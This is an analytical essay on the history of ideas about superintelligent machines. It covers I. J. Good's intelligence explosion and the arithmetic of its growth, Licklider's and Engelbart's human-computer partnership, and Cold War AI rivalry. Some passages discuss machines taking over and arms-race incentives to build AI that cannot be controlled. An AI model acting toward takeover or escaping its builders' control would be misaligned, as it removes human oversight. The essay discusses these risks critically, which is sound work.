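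Good steadily pushed back his predicted date. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. He was more optimistic than most specialists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. All of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. This suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be to build the first one, but it leaves open what would happen afterwards.

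### Why survival, and at what price

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He gave little argument for it. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might be able to solve the social problems they created as well as those "created by microbes and men". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat infers that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is plausible for a text written in 1963 and 1964.

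People could face problems they can't solve alone and still not need a machine that is better than people at everything. A system that designed vaccines would help against microbes even if it couldn't design its own successor. To justify his paper's opening sentence, Good would have had to show that narrower machines, or people using them, could not do enough in time.

Good tried to put a price on success. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world. Good used this sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, then about $280 million. At ten dollars per neuron, 200 times the price implied by his 1962 estimate, simulating every neuron in a brain would cost about $100 billion.

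A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes. If success were worth a megakeynes and failure lost only the millikeynes spent, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to break even. Almost any research programme would pass this test, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

The calculation also assumes that success would be beneficial. Good admitted that "the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. If a working machine has a 60% chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40% chance of doing a megakeynes of harm, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 megakeynes. If the chances are reversed, the expected value is −0.2 megakeynes, and it would be worth paying a great deal to prevent the project. The possible benefit and harm are so large compared with the cost of construction that the decision depends almost entirely on the odds of a good outcome, which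 Good did not estimate.

Until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working very closely together. He thought that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development. He therefore treated partnership as a stage on the way to a machine that would make the human partner unnecessary.

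### A machine made of assemblies

Most of the 1965 paper is about how the brain might store words and meanings, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. Ordinary computers of the period did one thing at a time. The cortex, by the figure Good now used, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and a large share of them work at once. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, though he wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may serve to compensate for that.

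Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly consists of many neurons that are active together for up to half a second and tend to quieten the rest of the cortex during that time. Each assembly corresponds to a single conscious element, such as a word. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups with denser connections. When an assembly fatigues and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They influence which assembly becomes active next, and two assemblies that share many subassemblies tend to activate each other.

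Reciting the digits of pi shows what the subassemblies add. Suppose a person has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. Different digits follow 5 at different points in pi, so the assembly for 5 can't determine the next digit alone. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part the person has memorised, the last six digits are enough. For example, the digit after 415926 is 5. In Good's theory, the subassemblies left over from those six digits are still active, though faded to different degrees, and together they select the assembly for 5.

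Good thought the machine would need to handle meanings because this saves storage. If each proposition can be worded in 100 ways, a machine that links two propositions by their wordings has to store 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations, but a machine that stores meanings needs only one. He thought the network would learn meaning through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve the theory of meaning first. He also suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that the connection between two neurons would be strong when one's transmitter was accurately tuned to the other's receiver.

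The argument for an explosion does not depend on any of this biology. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design the later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The design still matters for the first step. If engineers copy the brain without understanding it, a machine taught "its own construction" will learn only what the engineers know, and it will have to discover why it works before it can make more than small improvements.

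The same difficulty affects a machine that simply copies a human brain. Later writers call such copies emulations, and Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues often discuss them in their debate on the intelligence explosion. An emulation of an engineer would design machines about as well as the engineer. It could get more done than people by running faster or in more copies, but that alone would not give it better ideas.

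### What the gains add up to

Whether ability explodes depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the one before. If every generation is 20% better than its predecessor, ability grows about 38-fold after 20 generations (1.2²⁰). If the gain halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, ability levels off near 1.46 times the starting point. Each machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good said, but only the first case looks like an explosion.

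Gains can also shrink without ability ever reaching a limit. If the first generation gains 20%, the second 10%, the third 6.7% and so on, with each gain equal to 20% divided by the generation's number, ability roughly doubles in 20 generations and reaches only about 4.3 times the starting point after 1,000. It would eventually pass any level, but too slowly to leave anyone far behind.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Good's paragraph as the start of a question about growth rates, which is how much intelligence a system gains by reinvesting what it has in improving itself. He describes the economics of this as an open problem. Good's argument can't settle it, because a "better" machine could be 20% better or a hundredth of a percent better.

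Good himself raised one reason to expect diminishing returns. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. This would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred to explain it by anatomical limits that would not apply to a machine. The head may already be as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy, and a neuron may be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals.

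That reply removes one reason for thinking that intelligence has a limit near the human level, but it doesn't show that returns stay constant above that level. Good also passed on a warning from his colleague R. A. Fairthorne that experiments with small networks may be misleading about large ones. This makes the outcome harder to predict in either direction.

McCarthy's view of the field suggests a different reason to doubt Good's argument. Good estimated the machine's cost per neuron, as if money were the main obstacle. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order, and Muehlhauser quotes him as expecting it to take five to 500 years. If progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, a machine twice as able as its makers might still take a long time to make the next one. Good could have replied that a "baby Newton" is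 the sort of mind that has such ideas, but nobody knows whether breakthroughs come in proportion to ability.

### Work that thinking can't speed up

The calculation so far counts generations but leaves out time. Suppose the first redesign takes a year, and each new machine is 20% better and 20% faster at design. The second redesign takes ten months and the third a little over eight. Twenty generations then take less than six years, and the total never reaches six years no matter how many more follow. Since no physical process can go through endless generations in a fixed time, some limit that the calculation omits must slow or stop the process.

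Manufacturing and testing are the obvious candidates for steps that greater intelligence can't shorten. Suppose they take three months of each cycle. Twenty generations then take about 9.4 years. Design time eventually shrinks to almost nothing, leaving each generation just over three months long. At about four generations a year, with a 20% gain from each, ability roughly doubles annually. That is still very fast growth, but the three months of building and testing limit how fast it can get.

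If building and testing take two years, for instance because each generation needs a new kind of chip and a factory to make it, ability can't grow by more than about 10% a year in the long run. A long delay outside the design stage therefore needn't stop an intelligence explosion, but it can slow it to the pace of ordinary industrial progress.

Good's papers suggest two replies. The first is that an ultraintelligent machine could also improve the factories and the tests. Good had wanted the first machine to design a successor that was "far more economical". The second is that the machine could improve its programs without changing its hardware. Good noted in 1962 that people could already modify programs "in minutes rather than weeks". The second reply is stronger, but somebody still has to find out whether the new program is better, and for some abilities this requires long trials.

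Partial automation limits the speed of research in the same way that waiting time limits a very fast researcher. If machines do a quarter of the work of AI research instantly, research goes at most 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. The limit is 2 times at half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a laboratory can't tell how close it is to Good's explosion just from the share of its research that machines do. It would also have to know how long the remaining tasks take, and whether each round of improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one.

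The limits are clearer in the sciences that Good hoped the machines would transform. He expected medicine to make "giant strides every month", but even an ultraintelligent machine could not speed up a trial that has to follow patients for a year. In a note to Good's chapter, an editor added that some scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent machine for a very long time. The editor's example was psychical research, but that field has probably made little progress because the phenomena it studies don't exist.

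### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good seems to have changed his mind about the outcome late in life. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a biographical note about himself in the third person. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it. In the note, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

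Barrat is the only source for the report, and the passage is short. The report is believable because it quotes a document and is consistent with much of what Good had already published. Virginia Tech's 2005 reissue of the 1965 paper still had the word "survival" in the abstract under Good's name, but this is weak evidence against a change of mind, since a reissue normally keeps the original text.

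Barrat calls the note a U-turn, which is true of its opening sentence, but Good had never been a simple optimist. He had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he had said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) emphasised the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine along with its promise, and proposed starting an association to deal with those dangers.

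In the note, Good doesn't question the intelligence explosion itself. Machines could hardly take over unless they became as capable as he had predicted. In 1959 he had thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That assumes the builders are free to choose the aim and take the time to get it right. By 1998 he no longer believed that competing countries would have that freedom.

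## People and computers as partners: the rival aim

Good saw close work between people and computers as a stage on the way to a machine that could do without people. Other researchers made that partnership their goal. Some of them expected a person with the right computer to think better than anyone ever had, so not all of them were aiming for less ability than Good was. They differed from him more clearly over who should set the goals and judge the results.

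### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, published in Shannon and McCarthy's *Automata Studies*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked how people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human intellect, especially social and economic ones. He noted that intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200, and he compared waiting for a genius to breeding stronger slaves in ancient Rome. Engines had since solved the Romans' problem by letting a workman control a thousand horsepower, though his muscles supplied only a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio of 10,000 to 1 would give its user an IQ of a million.

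TIME's *Science* column explained the idea with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. The comparison is helpful, but the figure of a million means little because IQ compares people with one another and has no unit to multiply.

Ashby wanted to amplify the power of selection. In his view, solving a problem means selecting the answer from all the possible ones, and producing the possibilities is the easy part. He calculated that 73 binary digits could encode an equation of 13 symbols. If we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces that equation more than 100,000 times a second. It produces false equations just as readily, and a mathematician's skill lies in rejecting them.

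Ashby argued that selection can happen in two stages, so a machine can do more than its designer even if it selects only what the designer made it select. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then selects Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits.

In the same way, a designer could ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for an arrangement that meets these conditions, which the designer might never have found. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program, which can play better than its programmer if it computes more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures, but not if it contains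 only the good moves the programmer listed.

To make the selection automatic, Ashby connected the system he wanted to change to a device that could come to rest only when the conditions held and would feed in random changes until then. His Homeostat worked this way on a small scale, with four boxes of electrical components and about 300,000 random combinations of settings. If a bystander disturbed the settings, the machine tried one combination after another until its four needles were stable in the centre again. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would do this.

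The obvious difficulty is time. A problem with 1,000 parts and 100 options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test even at a million every microsecond. But if the machine can settle each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one test a second.

Ashby argued that social and economic problems often break up into smaller ones, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. This claim is the weakest part of his case, because wages, investment and fuel supplies affect one another. He also suggested searching for solutions in a model of the system. That would spare people from living through the failed trials, but an inaccurate model could give a wrong answer.

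Once built, Ashby's amplifier works "without further reference to the designer". It might meet a target for reducing violent crime by imposing a permanent curfew, and no one would be responsible for rejecting that solution. Despite its name, the amplifier is therefore closer to Good's machine than to a partnership between people and computers.

### Licklider's record of his own work

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted the person to stay involved throughout. He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree that can't reproduce without a certain insect, which in turn can't eat without the tree.

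Many systems that combined people and machines did not meet this standard. In some, the machine merely extended the operator's arm or eye. In others, engineers had tried to automate everything and left the operators with the tasks that remained. An employee who checks a program's output only because the program isn't yet reliable is not a partner by this standard either.

Licklider had looked for a study of how scientists and engineers spend their working time and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his own. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed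 to know in a few seconds.

The record is weak evidence about anyone else because it covers one person observing himself. He joked that the main thing he did was keep records. He hoped his results weren't typical but feared they were.

Even so, the figure shows how much he could hope to gain. In a 40-hour week, 85% is 34 hours of preparation, which leaves 6 hours of thinking. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, he could finish the week's work in those 6 hours, about 6.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if he had to spend time instructing the computer. But he also found that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work they involved. With a computer, he might therefore have chosen better problems, a benefit that this calculation doesn't count.

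### The division of labour

Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems. The computers of his time could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated. He also wanted computers to help people while events were still unfolding.

For the second aim, Licklider imagined directing a battle with the computers of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. It prints a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, which only suggests a tactic to explore by simulation. By then the battle is over. Licklider thought company presidents could usually wait for a briefing, but it would be dangerous to assume a military commander would have more than ten minutes to make a critical decision.

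In his partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which are so numerous that one comes up fairly often. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. It could make elementary evaluations of a proposed action when there was enough basis for a statistical analysis. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but would have "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

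The boundary was less firm than this list suggests. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also noted that people gave computers exact steps but gave each other goals, and he wanted computers to accept goals too. A computer that accepts a goal has to choose the steps itself, and some of those choices are judgments that a person used to make.

Licklider had a long list of equipment that the partnership needed but still lacked. Computers were too fast and expensive to serve one person at a time, so many users would have to share each machine. Users also needed a screen on which they and the computer could both draw and write. These two requirements conflicted because, as Kita (2003) explains in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, the time-sharing systems of around 1960 could not support heavy use of displays at the terminals. Licklider later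 worked on such problems when he headed ARPA's computing office.

### A partnership with an end date

Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he preferred to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". His case for partnership was about the years before that.

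Licklider based his estimate of how long the partnership would last on the work of a multidisciplinary group that studied the Air Force's future research. The group expected that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and that those years should be the most creative in human history.

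He did not name the group or include its report among his 27 references, so his readers couldn't check how the group had chosen 1980 or what it counted as "much" thinking. His own range is so wide that he can't have relied much on the date. His argument doesn't depend on it either, because even ten years of use might justify five years of development.

In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy looked back at the estimate after 64 years and was not sure that machines had reached this point. As far as he knew, people still made the militarily significant decisions. This is good evidence that 1980 was too early, but it is a poor test of what machines can do now, because an army may reserve a decision for its officers even if a machine could make it.

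### Engelbart's framework

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a broader idea of what to improve. He had once serviced radar screens, and he later recalled that they inspired a vision of himself at a large computer display, working in ways that changed rapidly. Within weeks of that vision, he committed his career to "augmenting the human intellect".

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out the plan. His institute and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored the study. He credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using the computer in this way, and also cited Ashby and a 1958 article by Good. The institute meant to reach AI researchers, since the report's mailing list included Ashby, Armer, Minsky and Newell, but the list doesn't show whether any of them replied.

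Engelbart argued that people never face complex problems with their native abilities alone. They also rely on artifacts such as pencils and computers, a language whose concepts divide up the world, methods for organising their work, and training in all three. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Improving one part can make it worth changing the others.

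His example was an imaginary writing machine with a stylus that could copy any printed line the user passed it over. At first it would only save typing. But if rearranging a draft took little effort, a writer could put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, and then keep more elaborate notes and try more complicated arguments. The machine could change how the writer thinks without doing anything we would call intelligent.

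Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier" because he didn't expect to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system. Ashby used the term for a machine that finds the answer by itself, whereas Engelbart's user has to understand the problem and work through it.

Engelbart saw no need to wait for more "intelligent" computers, and recommended helping programmers first. Better tools would make programmers more effective, and they would then build even better tools. This is the same kind of feedback as in Good's intelligence explosion, except that people still do part of the work in every round. Engelbart claimed much less for it than Good did, comparing the possible gains to the progress in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. He also said that his report offered possibilities without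 significant experimental results, so in 1962 his framework was still a hypothesis.

### How capable the pair could become

Licklider hoped that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He was therefore aiming beyond human ability, but he expected to get there by combining a person with a machine.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close connections between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the second and third routes "intelligence amplification", and still included it among the possible paths in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*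 (2005).

Vinge thought amplifying human thought was probably much easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. But the human part is hard to change. He estimated that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but said it would need an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. This difficulty matters because, unlike a machine working alone, the pair can work no faster than the person thinks unless the computer takes over some of the thinking.

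Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he concluded that he could not promise this. He thought amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite". People have also inherited a deadly competitiveness from evolution, and he thought a machine built from scratch might be more benign. These risks don't make machine control safer, but supporters of partnership do have to say which people will set the goals, because the safety of human control depends on who has it.

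Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in 1998, each with a computer, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary PCs won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move, so Licklider's interim seems to have lasted only a couple of decades in chess.

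### Ford, Hayes and Brynjolfsson on the goals of AI

Three years after attacking the Turing test, Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes argued in *On Computational Wings* (1998) that AI engineers should build machines that surpass or extend human mental abilities in useful ways, and that imitating human conversation contributes little to this. Their goal includes both superhuman performance and assistance. A pocket calculator provides both, since it is far better than its user at arithmetic, while the user still decides what to calculate.

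The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave a different reason to prefer assistance. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that workers whose skills a machine complements can demand a share of what it helps them produce, while workers whom it replaces lose their bargaining power. The trap is that they then lose political influence as well, which makes it hard for them to change the outcome. He thought that technologists, managers and policymakers all had too much incentive to replace people, partly because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

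He also argued that replacement is a limited ambition. If an inventor had automated every task that people did in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had much more leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes. This is a good argument against aiming only to match people, but a weaker one against trying to build Good's machine, which was supposed to invent new things itself.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment another's. Satellite navigation, for instance, replaced the street knowledge that London taxi drivers had spent years acquiring and allowed many people without it to drive for a living. A developer who wants to assist people therefore has to consider which people to assist, because a product that helps some may replace the work of others.

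### Do people with AI outperform AI alone?

Partnership is easiest to defend if the pair does better than either member alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, but few experiments had tested them.

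Two of the experiments show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The pair beat both the people and the AI working alone when the people were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to ignore it.

Without this skill, a person can make a more accurate system's results worse. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 80. If the doctor overrules the system in 20 cases without any insight into its errors, the pair will get 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 = 88 right on average, two fewer than the system alone. The doctor improves on the system only by being right more often than it is in the cases where they disagree. As systems improve, people have fewer errors to catch, and those that remain may be harder to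 notice.

Communication can fail as well. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion out of the model's reply. Licklider had called the difference between human and computer languages perhaps the most serious obstacle to symbiosis, and communication remains an obstacle even though computers now accept ordinary English.

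In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions and knew the answers. The experiments therefore tested only part of Licklider's idea, since he also wanted computers to help people work out what to ask.

Programmers working on their own projects are closer to what he and Engelbart had in mind. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describe a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks. The researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

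The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no gain. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the new trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

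## Rivalry between states as a reason to aim beyond human level

Rivalry between states limits a society's freedom to choose partnership on its merits, a freedom that supporters of partnership assume. A government that would prefer to stop at partnership, or at human-level AI, has to consider what happens if another government doesn't stop. I. J. Good eventually decided that international competition would make it impossible to hold the machines back. Others have concluded that their own country should build superhuman AI first.

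Some advocates of superhuman AI claim that a rival state is working on machines that surpass people. They argue that the first state to succeed will gain an advantage large enough to let it dictate terms before anyone catches up, and that their own state must therefore aim as high as the rival and move as fast as it can.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A rival's budget shows that the rival is trying, but not how close it is to succeeding. Even if a superhuman machine would be very powerful, a lead of a year or two might not last. And even if a rival is close and a lead would last, racing could do more harm than good, because a visible effort may make the rival hurry and hurried work may be careless.

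Suppose two equal states can each race or hold back, and racing takes effort worth 2. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If only one races, it gains 10, minus 2 for the effort, and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so after the effort each loses 2 on average. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 8 is better than 0 if the rival holds back and −2 is better than −10 if it races. Both states therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

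Now suppose that any race is likely to produce a machine its builders can't control, which lowers each state's payoff by another 9. A state that races alone now gets 10 − 2 − 9 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both hold back. But if its rival races, it gets −11 by joining in and −19 by holding back. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

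### Armer's visit to the Soviet Union

Armer saw intelligence as a continuum, which gave AI research a direction, and he saw the Soviet Union as a reason for Americans to hurry. He had visited Soviet computer centres in May 1959 and used what he learned there in his RAND paper, which a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates to 30 September 1960.

According to Armer, people there treated research on intelligent machines as "the number one problem". He also pointed to L. I. Gutenmacher's laboratory, which was closed to visitors. He admitted he had seen no substantive results that impressed him, but still concluded that the two countries were in a "technological race" and that this made it important to act.

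This is reasonable evidence that the Soviets were trying, but it only weakly suggests that they were close, because a visitor who can't enter a laboratory can't tell whether it contains a breakthrough or outdated equipment. Armer was also defending AI research against its American critics, so a Soviet effort helped his case whether or not it was succeeding.

If the Soviets had nothing impressive yet, the United States could have waited and caught up later. To rule out waiting, Armer needed to show that a country would have trouble recovering if it fell behind, and a tour of computer centres couldn't settle that.

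### The CIA's assessment of 1964

Four years later, the Central Intelligence Agency concluded in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and would continue to progress at least as fast as research in the West. The agency considered significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable" and thought Soviet engineers could probably build the equipment once the theories had become designs.

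The CIA analysts worked mainly from Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964. Soviet scientists were discussing the subject with unusual freedom, and the analysts took this as a sign of how much the regime valued it. Armer, by contrast, had drawn attention to a laboratory he couldn't enter. If secrecy and openness both count as signs of a serious effort, hardly any observation could be evidence against one.

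Much of the Soviet work the analysts described was on pattern recognition. At the computing centre of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, V. A. Kovalevskiy's reading machine reportedly failed on only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers, some of them half printed or distorted. It compared each image with transformed versions of stored standard images. This was good engineering, but it did little to bring machines closer to planning or reasoning. The analysts considered Soviet work in those areas to be at a very early stage, and they reported little progress in the West either.

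They also acknowledged that they had no agreed standard of comparison, because AI researchers belonged to competing schools. An American expert who found no Soviet work of his own kind would rate the Soviets low, while his opponents might credit them with avoiding a dead end. The judgment that the two countries were level was therefore rough, and both could still have been decades away from a machine that could match people, let alone surpass them.

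According to the analysts, many Soviet researchers believed that slow evolution had left the human brain with limited memory and speed. They reasoned that a perfect copy would do no better than the brain at the tasks people now faced, so they saw a need to build machine "brains" that surpassed human ones. This passage seems to confirm the worst American fears, but the statement the analysts quoted from M. V. Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, is much milder. He said, as Armer could have said about aeroplanes and birds, that engineers should copy nature creatively and select techniques that give better results than nature achieved.

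These researchers justified surpassing people by the complexity of the tasks. The analysts wrote that Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential to running an increasingly complex economy and society. Such machines would help when the data were incomplete, or complete but too plentiful for any person to use. A computer that scheduled the output of thousands of factories would surpass people at that task without having to surpass them at any other.

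The analysts did think that success could strengthen a rival. They argued that if AI greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy, it would be especially valuable to a relatively monolithic system like the Soviet one. This supports the claim that AI could bring an advantage, though a better-run economy would probably take years to change the balance of power.

Soviet scientists disagreed about how capable machines could become. At a conference of about 1,000 specialists in Moscow in June 1962, the neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin argued that a machine can solve only the problems people assign to it, using methods people put into it. V. M. Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems while solving a large one. Glushkov thought a machine could be "smarter" than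 one person or even a group, but not smarter than human society as a whole. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares it only with individuals, so Glushkov could have accepted that such a machine was possible and still denied that it would surpass human society as a whole.

### What the Soviet programme was for

The CIA's forecast can be checked against historical research. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) uses the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to study AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. It shows what became of the Soviet effort, but not exactly how the two countries compared in 1964.

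In the 1960s, Soviet researchers did most of this work under cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The Academy first gave "AI" an official place in its structure in 1973. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who did the most to establish the field, told fellow members in 1986 that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". The prevailing Soviet view was that a computer is a tool for extending human creativity, that thinking is a product of society, and that no machine could think on its own. This view is closer to Licklider's and Engelbart's than to Good's.

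The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov shows how a rival can look more ambitious from outside. The CIA's analysts described him as optimistic about modelling the brain and quoted his view that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being could justly be called a thinking being. Kirtchik quotes him as saying in the same period, "In practice, I am a big sceptic." He thought a thinking machine was possible in principle but doubted that existing computers were anywhere near it. Anyone who read only the remark the CIA quoted would have thought the Soviets were closer to building one than he did.

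The programme was mainly about control. Glushkov campaigned for a nationwide automated system to manage the economy, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, but the state never built it in the form he wanted. In the 1980s, Pospelov's "Granite" project was meant to join the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network that could use written descriptions as well as numbers. Its most ambitious aim was to help coordinate national planning.

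By the mid-1970s, leading Soviet specialists thought they matched the Americans in theory, and were ahead in some areas, but were behind in funding, training, equipment and applications. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 people capable of leading an AI project. Pospelov estimated that 250 people were working in the field in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand. He had a reason to emphasise the gap because he wanted more support for Soviet AI, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it entirely.

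Like Armer, who had cited the Soviets to support American research, Pospelov cited the Americans to support Soviet research. He contrasted the poor state of Soviet information technology with that of the leading capitalist countries, and in 1987 the Academy established the AI council he had asked for. Both men had real evidence that the other country was working on AI. Two countries can therefore keep each other racing even if neither planned to dominate.

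American fears were partly justified. The Soviet government did support the research, and the CIA was probably right that Soviet theory was equal to American theory. But the CIA was wrong to expect the Soviets to keep pace, and it overestimated their ability to turn theories into equipment. The fear of a decisive advantage was the least justified, because such an advantage required a machine that neither country knew how to build.

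### How a small lead could become decisive

In the 1960s, some Western writers expected very capable machines for reasons unrelated to the Cold War. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway's *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) claims that a general-purpose digital computer "can think in every sense of the word", provided that thinking is explicitly defined. Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968) quotes this as the plainest answer to whether machines can think. If the claim is true, it applies to computers in every country, so a rival state could conceivably build a thinking machine. But it doesn't show that any country is close to doing so or that coming second would be a disaster.

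The Playboy essay does mention a chess match then under way between a computer in Moscow and one in California. It also predicts a "chain reaction" like Good's intelligence explosion, with each generation of machines lasting perhaps a few months. Such a process could turn a small lead into a large one, but the essay focuses more on what people would do with their leisure.

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) explained how a lead might become decisive. The paper contains an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence", but it is mostly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Gubrud argued that a machine with roughly human intelligence could run the factories without people, so a country's arsenal could grow as fast as its factories could copy themselves.

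Gubrud suggested that an advanced system might copy itself in as little as 15 minutes, so a country that started one generation late would have about half its rival's forces. A country that started an hour late would be four generations behind and outnumbered 16 to 1, and a two-hour delay would make it 256 to 1. But if forces doubled only once a year, a country that started six months late would be outnumbered by 1.4 to 1. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends heavily on how fast the leader's strength grows. The 15-minute figure is an assumption about a machine that nobody has built, and the speed of growth in Good's intelligence explosion is also uncertain.

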